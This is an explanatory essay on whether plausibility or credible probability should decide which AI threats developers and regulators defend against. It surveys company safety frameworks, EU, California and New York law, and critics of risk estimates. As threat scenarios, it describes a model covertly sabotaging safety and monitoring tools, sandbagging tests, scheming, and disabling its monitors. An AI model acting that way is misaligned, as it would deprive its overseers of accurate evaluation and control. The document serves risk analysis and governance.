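# Plausibility or Probability as the Standard for Choosing Which AI Threats to Defend Against

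## What has to be decided, and what the two standards mean

Companies that build the most capable AI models, and the governments that regulate them, have to choose which catastrophes to prepare for. Examples include a terrorist group using a model to make a pathogen, a cyberattack on a power grid, and an AI system escaping its developer's control. Most such events have never happened, so no one can estimate their frequency from past cases. Preparing for each one takes testers' time, safeguards, and a written argument that the safeguards work, so a developer needs a rule for deciding which scenarios justify the effort.

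Under a plausibility standard, a threat qualifies for defense once someone can identify a causal path to severe harm that fits existing knowledge, even if no one can say how likely that path is. Under a probability standard, a threat qualifies only when someone can give it a credible probability, meaning a number or a usefully narrow range based on data, a tested model, or the judgment of forecasters with a relevant track record.

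A developer using either rule can mistakenly ignore a real threat or spend on one that is not real. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the policymaker's version of this problem as an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly and evidence about their dangers arrives slowly, so early action may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Knowledge is especially limited for catastrophic risks. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (World Internet Conference, 2026), the conditions that could trigger them are still not understood well enough.

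Ignoring a real threat can lead to a disaster that nobody tested for. Guarding against an unreal one also does harm, but the harm is less visible. The biological skills that speed up drug discovery are similar to those that could help someone make a weapon, so a filter meant to stop weapon-makers may also block legitimate biologists. Testers also have limited time, so *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), a paper comparing AI testing with older practice in computer security, recommends ranking threats before testing begins.

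### Threat models, frameworks, red teams and safety cases

A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by what steps, and with what consequences. Analysts build one in two ways, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They may start with a catastrophe, such as the release of a biological weapon, and work back to the places where a model would help the attacker, or start with something a model does well and work forward to its misuse. One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), describes scenarios by the tasks an attacker would give the model, the capabilities they would exploit and the other tools involved. These scenarios, according to the policy, cover an essential part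 of the route to catastrophe but not all of it, since much of the route lies outside the model.

Threat models inform a developer's frontier safety framework, a published policy that lists the severe risks the developer tracks and what it will do when a model becomes capable of causing them. Anthropic and OpenAI published early versions in late 2023, and twelve companies issued or updated one in 2025. Most of these frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. The commitments typically take an if-then form. For example, if a model can meaningfully help novices create chemical or biological weapons, the developer will add tighter security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring.

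Developers use red teams to find out what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. A red team is a group of people or an automated system that attacks an AI system to expose its weaknesses. The red-team scope is the set of attackers, methods and harms that the developer asks the team to consider. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) recommends pairing each area of testing with a question: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" Some testers receive open-ended instructions, while others work from threat models set in advance. These instructions limit which harms an exercise can reveal. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and concludes that risk coverage is "a design decision rather than a discovery". If a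 red team finds no problems, that is little evidence of safety against attackers the testers were not told to imitate.

A safety case sets out, step by step, the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and other safety-critical industries adopted it. Those industries develop the safety case alongside the system, from early design to decommissioning. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases mostly appear after development, as a justification for release.

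Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its top claim was that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The argument was that a scheming model would need both great skill at stealth and an awareness of its own situation, and that tests showed Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them. Six outside reviewers examined the safety case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Among other problems, they could not tell whether it was meant to cover a human misusing a model that was also scheming. Their doubt concerned the coverage claim, which is the claim that a safety case analyses all the threats that matter. A coverage claim is incomplete without a standard for what counts as a threat.

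### Four grades of claim

People who call a threat "possible" may mean very different things, and it helps to separate four.

A threat is *logically possible* if its description contains no contradiction. A chatbot setting off an earthquake by printing a certain sentence is logically possible, but nobody can name a single step between the sentence and the earthquake. A threat is *plausible* if someone can name the steps and each of them fits existing knowledge. It is *estimated within a range* when analysts can also put reasoned bounds on its probability, even if the bounds are wide or rest heavily on judgment. It is *credibly quantified* when data, a tested model or proven forecasters support a specific number or a narrow range. Liver damage from a new drug is credibly quantified because physicians know what the injury looks like and how much harm it does, and trials produce enough cases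 to estimate how often a given dose causes it.

The grades measure how much people know about a threat, not how likely it is, so a credibly quantified danger may be extremely rare and a merely plausible one may be imminent.

In one scenario, a person with little training uses a model to make and release a pathogen. The steps are easy to list: choose an agent, obtain the materials, grow the agent, and spread it. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions, and that it remains hard to judge how much the need for physical materials still limits attackers. Experiments can measure some of the steps. In a 2024 RAND study, researchers playing malign groups planned biological attacks, and access to a language model made little appreciable difference to their plans. That result applies to the models of the time, but researchers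 can repeat the method on newer ones. Forecasters can also start from the history of biological weapons. The scenario is therefore plausible, and forecasters can estimate parts of it within a range. To quantify the whole scenario credibly, they would also need to know how many people will try and how many of those will get past the practical obstacles.

In the other scenario, a model sabotages safety research. Its developer has it work on the tools that monitor and test AI systems. The model has aims the developer did not intend, and it quietly weakens those tools. A later model then exploits the weakness. The reviewers of the DeepMind safety case describe this route and add that staff who rely too heavily on AI could create the same weakness even if the model had no bad intent.

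The step in which one bad change slips past ordinary controls has precedents. In July 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The incident is not evidence of how often a model would try to make such a change or succeed in hiding it. The Frontier Model Forum calls threats from autonomous AI behaviour entirely novel and notes that they lack established methods of assessment. An expert could still give a probability if pressed, but there are few past cases to check it against, so the scenario counts as plausible, on thinner evidence than the pathogen scenario.

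### Risk, uncertainty, and three ways to lack a number

Economists have long distinguished between what is plausible and what can be credibly quantified. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. With risk, we know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with house fires. An insurer cannot predict which house will burn, but it can predict the total losses across thousands of policies. With uncertainty, there is usually no such group because the situation is too nearly unique. Knight gave the example of a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory, where no set of past decisions is similar enough to provide a real probability of error.

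Knight thought that people in the manufacturer's position still estimate probabilities, and often also estimate how far to trust those estimates. He also held that their situation differs from insurance in degree, since almost every case has some basis for comparison. When there are no similar events, one can sometimes group the same person's past judgments and see how often they were right. This is why a forecaster's track record can be accepted as backing for a credible probability.

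The distinction between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty also does not settle which standard a developer should use. Knight observed that it makes no difference to how people act when they are deciding a single case, because they treat their best guess like any other probability.

"Unquantifiable" has since come to cover at least three different problems. They are easiest to tell apart in the sum that a full calculation would need. Expected loss is the probability of each harm multiplied by its size, added up over all the possible harms:

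expected loss = (p₁ × L₁) + (p₂ × L₂) + … + (pₙ × Lₙ)

Here each p is the probability of one harm, each L is the size of the loss it would cause, and n is the number of harms on the list.

Sometimes everyone agrees on what to measure, but nobody has measured it, so a value of p or L is missing. More experiments or better incident records could supply it.

Sometimes there is no agreed model. Two biologists may both accept that a chatbot helps novices complete a laboratory task, and still disagree about whether difficulty with that task is what stops real attackers. They will put very different values of p into the sum, and more results of the same kind will not bring their estimates closer.

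Sometimes the list of outcomes is also incomplete, which leaves terms out of the total and makes it too low, however good the remaining numbers are. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that frontier AI has this problem in addition to the one Knight described, because many of its possible harms have not been imagined. The paper sorts catastrophic events into the unimagined, the imagined that have not yet occurred, and the observed. It proposes that one group write detailed scenarios, which moves events out of the unimagined class, and that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each.

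A threat that nobody has thought of is a problem for both standards, because it has neither a probability nor an identified causal path. Much of this problem falls under deep uncertainty, in which people can describe the outcomes at least in part but cannot justify a single probability for them. There are formal decision rules for such situations.

### Four places where the standard applies

A debate about "the" standard can hide the fact that a developer has to choose one at four separate points.

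| Decision | Under a plausibility standard | Under a probability standard |
|---|---|---|
| Which threats to study | Those with an identifiable causal path to severe harm | Those with a credible probability high enough to matter |
| When to trigger safeguards | When tests can no longer rule out that the model could play its part in the path | When the estimated probability of harm passes a set level |
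| How strong to make them | Strong enough to block the path against the attackers in the threat model | Strong enough to bring expected loss below a set limit |
| What evidence shows that they suffice | An argument that leaves no credible doubt about any step | An estimate that the remaining probability lies below the limit |

The companies' criteria for choosing what to study generally start from a credible pathway to extreme harm. The Frontier Model Forum adds that an unlikely risk can still be credible, but it also warns developers against becoming overly speculative.

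Triggering is a separate decision, because a developer may study a threat for years before changing users' access. *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (Bengio et al., 2025) reports that three leading developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models could help with biological weapons. Under this cannot-rule-out trigger, it was enough that the developers could no longer show that a model could not help. They did not need to show that it could, or that an attack was likely.

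Once safeguards are due, someone has to decide how much protection is enough. Frameworks usually handle this with another threshold, for the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues note that frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk, as is done in aviation and nuclear power. Without such a limit, developers have to judge whether the safeguards block the path to harm well enough.

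The two standards are easiest to confuse in the remaining decision, which is about evidence. A safety case has to show that a system is "acceptably safe", a phrase that can be interpreted in more than one way. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes building safety cases into company frameworks to demonstrate that the likelihood of catastrophe is below an acceptable threshold. The reviewers of the DeepMind case used plausibility to set the burden of proof. They wrote that the top claim needs greater confidence behind it if plausible pathways to severe harm exist. Their method aims for an argument that leaves no credible doubt that could change the conclusion.

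A developer can use both standards. It might study sabotage because the path is plausible, and tighten access once tests cannot rule out the capability. It might then choose between two safeguards by estimating which reduces expected loss more per dollar, and finally claim in a safety case that the remaining probability of disaster is below one in a million. The developer needs a probability estimate for that last claim, though it did not need one to decide that the threat was worth addressing. A regulator could do the reverse, requiring a credible probability before a company has to act on a threat and then accepting a purely qualitative argument that the company's safeguards are good enough.

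## Which standard AI companies and AI laws now use

Most of the rules now in force cover a threat once someone can trace a path from an AI model to severe harm, without requiring anyone to say how likely that path is. Companies consider probability later, when they judge whether their safeguards are good enough, and they usually express it in words rather than numbers. Two partial exceptions are Anthropic, which weighs likelihood when it chooses which threats to analyse, and the European Union's AI Act, which includes probability in its definition of risk, though neither requires a numerical estimate.

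Companies revise their frameworks often. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting it by August 2026 because its models were approaching or reaching danger levels that had been hypothetical when the company wrote most of the document. The existing thresholds still applied on September 1, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated a new model against them. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* announced work on another framework, for the safety arguments the company wants to see before a large training run continues. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, dates from April 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. Meta's *Advanced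 AI Scaling Framework* is the second version of what Meta used to call its Frontier AI Framework.

### A causal path, and a way to test for it

OpenAI divides dangerous capabilities into Tracked Categories, which it tests for and prepares safeguards against, and Research Categories, which it studies. It tracks a capability if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

- *Plausible.* OpenAI can identify "a causal pathway for a severe harm", and frontier AI enables it.
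- *Measurable.* OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
- *Severe.* A plausible threat model leads to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- *Net new.* Nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale and cost and with those attackers, using the tools of about 2021.
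- *Instantaneous or irremediable.* People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can stop it from following.

None of the five criteria addresses how probable the harm is. "Measurable" comes closest, but OpenAI measures the model's ability. In biology, for example, it tests whether a model can give a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological threat, meaning more help than the novice could get from the tools available in 2021. Testers can determine this without knowing how many novices will try, or the other figures needed to estimate the probability of an attack.

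A threat can be measurable in OpenAI's sense even when its probability is unknown. For self-improvement, OpenAI measures how much a model can speed up AI research. One sign that a model has reached the top threshold is that, for several months, developing a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Yet OpenAI describes the possible consequences as "hard-to-predict".

Before applying the criteria, OpenAI makes an overall assessment of whether a capability presents "a real risk of severe harm". It sets no minimum probability for a risk to count as real. According to a footnote in the framework, new kinds of risk may require developers to have significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized".

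A capability that fails a criterion can still become a Research Category. OpenAI uses this label when a capability needs more study before anyone can measure it rigorously, or when it causes no severe harm directly but could weaken the safeguards against something else. The five Research Categories are long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI commits to developing threat models for these categories, improving the tests and, where feasible, publishing summaries. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reviews the findings and can recommend moving a category up.

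A model that quietly sabotages safety tools falls under OpenAI's category "undermining safeguards". OpenAI does not yet track this threat or sandbagging as a danger in its own right, and it has set no level of the ability to undermine safeguards that would block a release by itself. Both threats can still affect the evidence OpenAI demands for the dangers it does track. If a model has reached a high threshold in biology and is also able or inclined to undermine safeguards, OpenAI may require its argument for the biological safeguards to hold up against such a model. For sandbagging, testers may have to assume a conservative upper bound on what the model can really do.

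The criteria can also remove a threat that a company used to track. OpenAI's first framework covered persuasion, and its top threshold described a model that could "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their interests. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the new version no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI explained that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". The blogger thezvi quotes this explanation in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and found it "entirely unpersuasive". He accepted that many aspects of persuasion need a society-wide response, but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking it.

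OpenAI acknowledges that it drew partly on Meta's framework for its criteria. Meta's four criteria are that an outcome must be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Meta counts an outcome as plausible only if it has an identifiable causal pathway and "one or more simulatable threat scenarios along that pathway". Meta kept this requirement from its earlier framework, saying it makes for "an implementable, evidence-led approach". Meta's staff and outside experts describe how an attack would unfold, work out which abilities the attacker would need from the model, and design tests of those abilities.

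Both companies therefore use plausibility plus a practical condition, which sets aside threats that are hard to test. This condition is sensible for a policy that engineers have to follow, since a threshold nobody can test is hard to enforce. But it differs from a probability standard, because a threat that is hard to test can still be quite likely.

Meta partly relaxes the condition for loss of control, which it defines as people losing the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system, with no way to regain it. Meta does not try to list the harms that might follow, because it considers many of them not reasonably foreseeable. It looks instead at two earlier failures that it can describe and test for: losing the ability to evaluate a model before deployment, and losing the ability to monitor it in use. One scenario under the second is an AI system that disables or corrupts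 its monitors, which is close to the sabotage scenario. For the rest of the path, Meta writes that it will "assume that catastrophic harm would eventually materialize". This large assumption replaces a causal account of the remaining steps and lets Meta cover a threat that would fail a strict demand for a complete path.

Meta adds in its framework that it "cannot claim to have anticipated all potential threat scenarios". This matters for coverage claims in safety cases, because a company can show that it tested every scenario on its list, but the list may be incomplete.

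### Foreseeable paths and likely harms

Google also starts from the causal path. It sets its principal thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, by analysing "the main foreseeable paths through which a model could result in severe harm". It then works out the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow such a path.

"Foreseeable" is close to "plausible" here, in that someone can name the steps in advance. "Main" adds a ranking. Google does not explain how it tells a main path from a minor one, but the way it chose its four risk areas suggests that likelihood matters. It chose weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research combined with misalignment because, based on early research, it thinks significant or severe risks "may be most likely to arise" there. Google therefore compared likelihoods to make the list, but an outsider could not check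 that comparison.

Google also uses the language of expected loss. A model reaches the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when it gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". "Severe scale" could describe either the expected harm or the attack itself. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The additional expected harm is ten deaths a year, which may fall short of severe scale, although an attack that kills 100,000 people surely meets it. The framework contains no figure that would settle the matter.

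In practice, Google runs tests based on the scenarios in its threat models and combines the results with expert judgment, rather than doing this calculation. It acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

Among the four companies, Anthropic gives likelihood the most explicit role in choosing threats. In an appendix to its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic explains that it studies a wide variety of risks but that concentrating on a few of the gravest should produce better safeguards. It prioritizes threats with "a combination of high potential damages and high likelihood for these potential damages". AI must also have a clear role in creating the risk, beyond what other technologies and background conditions contribute.

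A footnote links the first criterion to expected damages, which are the same as the expected loss defined earlier. Anthropic reports that it sometimes estimates these roughly and sometimes reasons informally about which threats are likely to score high. If it multiplies likelihood by harm, a very large harm can make up for a low likelihood. Its choice of threats fits that reading, since one of the four it analyses is the production of new kinds of chemical or biological weapons, potentially far more destructive than COVID-19, and it describes this threat model as "inherently uncertain".

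Anthropic also gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless it has specific reasons to expect AI to change that pattern. The pathogen scenario depends on this exception because small groups have seldom carried out mass-casualty biological attacks. The case for including it has to be that a model could supply the expertise such groups have lacked.

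Anthropic's other considerations include whether work on one threat would help with others and whether a threat would give early warning. The harder a threat is to notice and respond to in time, the more reason there is to concentrate on prevention. This consideration weighs against a strict probability standard, because the threats that give the least warning are often those with the fewest observations from which to estimate a probability.

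In applying the criteria to sabotage by AI models, which has no history to consult, Anthropic bases the likelihood on how people use the models and does not give a probability. It considers serious sabotage very unlikely if models cannot reliably carry out complex tasks and humans review all their work. If models do the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, it considers the harm "highly plausible", and the likelihood then also depends on whether the models have dangerous goals and how closely people monitor them.

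As a shortcut for estimating the size of the harm, Anthropic supposes that sabotage raises the probability of a later global catastrophe by half. If the original probability is p and the loss is L, the expected loss rises from p × L to 1.5 × p × L, so sabotage adds half the expected loss from the catastrophe itself. This holds whatever p is, so the shortcut is useful for ranking two threats when nobody knows the absolute probability of either. However, the increase of a half is an example, and Anthropic offers no measurement to support it. The shortcut also doesn't help in comparing sabotage with a threat that leads to a different catastrophe.

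Anthropic rated the overall risk from sabotage and from known types of weapon as "very low but not negligible", the risk from automated research as "very low", and the risk from new types of weapon as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". These verbal estimates are not credible probabilities in the sense used here, because readers cannot tell what range of numbers "very low" covers.

The criteria also have limited influence. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires Anthropic to explain how it chose its threats in each risk report, every three to six months, so the criteria can change from one report to the next. But every report must cover four threats, however likely they currently seem: known types of chemical and biological weapons, new types of these weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

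Each company classifies the sabotage scenario differently. Anthropic makes it a priority, Meta covers it through the loss of monitoring, OpenAI keeps it in a Research Category, and Google assigns the relevant skills, stealth and situational awareness, to a lower tier of threshold. The four companies probably mostly agree on the path from a sabotaged tool to a catastrophe, but they differ in what they require besides a path.

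### What makes a company act

Once a threat is in scope, the usual trigger for action is what the model can do. None of the four requires the estimated probability of harm to pass a set figure first.

OpenAI's framework sets two capability levels. A model reaches "High" if it significantly expands an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. A model reaches "Critical" if there is a real chance that it opens up a new kind of route to severe harm, with "no ready precedent". Safeguards must then also apply during development, and the framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would be sufficient. The strictest requirements therefore apply to threats that have no record of past frequency.

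Meta similarly places a model in its "critical" tier if, among other conditions, the model would uniquely enable a threat scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. This includes new catastrophic risks "whose likelihood or severity we cannot adequately characterize or bound". The lack of an estimate can be a reason for Meta to restrict access to the model and stop work until it has completed its risk assessment and put safeguards in place, whereas under a strict probability standard it would be a reason to leave the threat out.

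Several triggers go further and apply when a model's ability is in doubt. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document written to meet legal requirements, OpenAI reports that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence. It did so again in August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. The reasoning is that a poor score on a well-designed test can help show that a model lacks an ability, but a good score does not prove that the model could carry out a real attack, because the test only approximates one. OpenAI also treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's ability, since users may later find better ways to draw it out.

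Meta applies the same reasoning in its cybersecurity tests. Testers begin with simple hacking exercises, such as breaking into a single vulnerable machine, and give the model ten attempts at each. If its success rate stays below 75 percent in every category of exercise, Meta concludes that the model is not high-risk. If it reaches 75 percent in any category, Meta provisionally rates the model high-risk and delays the planned deployment until it has finished harder tests, including attacks on a network of many machines with standard defences.

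Google sets alert thresholds somewhat below its critical levels so that a model should not pass a critical level unnoticed between assessments. Its definition of the critical level for stealth and situational awareness also includes the phrase "cannot rule out".

### How much protection is enough

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic express some of their standards in terms of likelihood, but none of them states what probability it would accept. OpenAI evaluates "the likelihood that severe harms could actually occur" with its safeguards in place, and releases a model when the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Google considers its measures adequate if they have reduced the increase in the likelihood of harm to "an acceptable level". It may consider how often related events have occurred in the past, so a history of few attempts at misuse can justify weaker safeguards. Anthropic recommends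 that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm.

Where exact numbers do appear, they measure something other than the probability of catastrophe. As an illustration of its standard for biological risks, Meta would require a model to refuse or safely answer at least 80 percent of a set of dangerous questions, or at least 40 percent when testers use a typical collection of techniques for getting around safeguards. These percentages describe the model's replies. Turning them into a probability of catastrophe would require knowing who is asking, how often they try and what they could do with an answer. The number of attempts alone makes a large difference. If each attempt had an independent 40 percent chance of refusal, an attacker who tried five times would have only about a 1 percent chance of being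 refused every time.

The companies also limit their protection on grounds of cost and feasibility, which are separate from plausibility and probability. Anthropic's current level of security for its more capable models aims to stop most attackers from stealing them, but not state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company, a small number of groups with comparable resources, or sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explains that defending against these attackers would take more investment in security than it has made so far. It does not argue that such thefts are implausible or improbable.

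Google weighs the downsides of protection more openly. It notes that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks, but recommends moderate security because it thinks automated defences may soften the effects of a theft and stricter security would probably hold back innovation too much. It may also accept a release because other companies already offer equally capable models with fewer safeguards, so the added risk is small. A plausible and severe threat can therefore stay in scope but lead to little extra protection.

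Anthropic's policy also separates its recommendations for the whole industry from what the company itself plans to do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally, because the overall danger also depends on what other developers do.

### The European Union's test

The EU's AI Act comes closest to writing a probability standard into law. Article 3 defines risk as a combination of "the probability of an occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". It also defines systemic risk, which is specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most capable general-purpose models. Such a risk has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A systemic risk therefore has a probability by definition,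 but a regulator can recognise one because its effects are foreseeable.

The duties attached to systemic risk apply without anyone first estimating that probability. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The amount of computation is a proxy for danger that a regulator can check. Developers of such models have had to assess and mitigate systemic risks since August 2025.

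The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out a way to comply with the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, and Meta declined. Signatories list the risks that could stem from their model and decide which are systemic. The systemic risks must always include these four: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each systemic risk, signatories develop scenarios and then estimate the probability and severity of the harm.

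The last step calls for an estimate of probability, which may be quantitative, partly quantitative or qualitative, so a signatory can enter "unlikely" in a table next to "high impact". The estimate must use methods at least as good as the state of the art, which is a weak requirement where those methods are undeveloped. For the four specified risks, companies must do the analysis even if their estimate is low. The Code therefore requires companies to consider probability but does not let them ignore a threat because they lack a probability for it.

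OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* summarises how the company complies. OpenAI reports that it estimates the severity and probability of harm for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but is still in the early stages of finding an approach to manipulation. Where "appropriate and practicable", it expresses its estimates as risk tiers that describe what a model can do. The middle tier for biological weapons repeats the High threshold of the *Preparedness Framework* almost word for word, including its references to novices and the tools of 2021.

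The two OpenAI documents also cover different threats. The legal framework includes manipulation because the Code requires it, but manipulation is not one of the *Preparedness Framework*'s Tracked Categories. When OpenAI (2026) introduced the legal framework in May, it described the *Preparedness Framework* as still "the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

### American laws and bills

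California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

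The law attaches no probability to "foreseeable" or "material". "Foreseeable" seems to mean roughly that a causal path to the harm exists. "Material" presumably excludes risks too slight to matter, which requires some judgment of likelihood, but a court would have to decide how likely a risk must be. The pathogen scenario very probably meets both requirements. The sabotage scenario is harder to classify. A model that weakens monitoring tools may be evading its developer's control, but the deaths or damage would come later, perhaps through a different model, and a lawyer could dispute whether they arose from a single incident.

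SB 53 also sets a much lower bar for severity than OpenAI's framework, which counts harm as severe starting at harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Smaller disasters are more common and leave more records, so an analyst has a better chance of estimating the probability of a billion-dollar cyberattack than of one a hundred times as costly.

California law mostly lets AI companies decide when a risk requires action. A large developer must publish a framework that explains, among other things, which thresholds it uses to judge whether a model "could pose a catastrophic risk" and how it applies safeguards in response. The state can penalise a developer that does not follow its own framework, but the law does not set a level of risk at which a release becomes illegal. It therefore holds companies to the differing thresholds described above.

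The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Applying that test would have required weighing the likelihood and size of the harm against the model's benefits and the cost of precautions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments dropped the ban and brought the act close to California's approach, in which developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The act does not bind anyone until it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

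The tests in Congress are still proposals. The strictest to attract attention in 2026 is in a draft bill that came from Anthropic, according to press reports in October. Under the draft, the government would have to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it. None of the other texts includes a requirement about timing. Evidence that a group was using a model to grow a pathogen might meet this test, but evidence that a model had planted a weakness in a monitoring tool, for a later model to exploit at some unknown date, almost certainly would not.

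The draft also moves the burden of proof from the developer, where a cannot-rule-out trigger puts it, to the government, which would have to show that the model poses an imminent danger. Anthropic could consistently support both, since a company may hold itself to a stricter standard than it would let a government enforce. But a threat could then be plausible enough for a developer to restrict its own model and still fall far short of what a regulator would need to stop a less careful developer.

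The table sets out the standards in each text.

| Text | Standard for entering scope | Standard for triggering action |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | A causal path to severe harm, with tests of the relevant ability; also net new, and instantaneous or irremediable | The model reaches a High or Critical capability threshold |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | "Foreseeable and material" risk of severe harm | The model reaches a risk tier, or OpenAI cannot rule out that it has |
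| Anthropic | High damage combined with high likelihood, a clear role for AI, and a check against history; four threats always included | The model reaches a capability or usage threshold, which for sabotage means that serious harm is "plausible" |
| Google | The "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm | The model reaches a capability level; an earlier alert threshold prompts a response plan |
| Meta | A causal path with at least one scenario that testers can simulate; also catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable | The model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario; a provisional high rating applies in cybersecurity until harder tests are complete |
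| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Actual or reasonably foreseeable effects on a large scale; four risks always included | The risk, estimated in numbers or words, is not acceptable under the developer's own tiers |
| California, SB 53 | "Foreseeable and material risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The developer's own published thresholds |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended (from January 2027) | Catastrophic risk, on the California model | The developer's own published framework |
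| Reported Anthropic draft of a federal bill (not law) | Catastrophic risk | The government shows a court that the risk is imminent |

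## The case for requiring a credible probability

Companies and regulators mostly decide which AI threats to cover without asking how likely they are. Some critics think this is a mistake, especially when a government cites such a threat to limit what people may build or publish. Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, make the most detailed version of this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024).

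Narayanan and Kapoor start from the principle that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". A policymaker who acts on a probability must therefore be able to explain where the number came from. If Narayanan and Kapoor announced an 80 percent chance that aliens would land on Earth within ten years, nobody would act on that figure before asking for the evidence. They want people to ask for the evidence behind estimates that AI will cause human extinction, too.

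### Why they reject the numbers

In their account, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by citing past frequencies, a model of the process, or personal judgment.

Past frequencies can be used to estimate probabilities where there is a group of similar cases, which forecasters call a reference class, as Knight observed of insurance. Choosing a different set of drivers might change a car insurer's estimate by 20 percent, which the insurer can tolerate. For extinction caused by AI, forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution, and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster needs to know.

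A good model can make up for a lack of observed cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and know how the frequency falls as the energy rises, so they can extrapolate to larger ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies long enough to ruin agriculture worldwide. The risk from AI depends on how the technology progresses and how people govern it, and nobody has a comparable model of either. Some researchers have estimated the computing power that human-level AI would need by assuming that it matches the brain's. Even if they are right, the figure does not help anyone estimate the chance of losing control of AI.

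The only remaining basis for a probability is judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor call estimates based on it "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a 2022 tournament on existential risks, participants spent months trying to persuade each other. Afterward, an AI expert at the 75th percentile gave a probability of extinction at least 100 times that of a forecasting specialist at the 25th.

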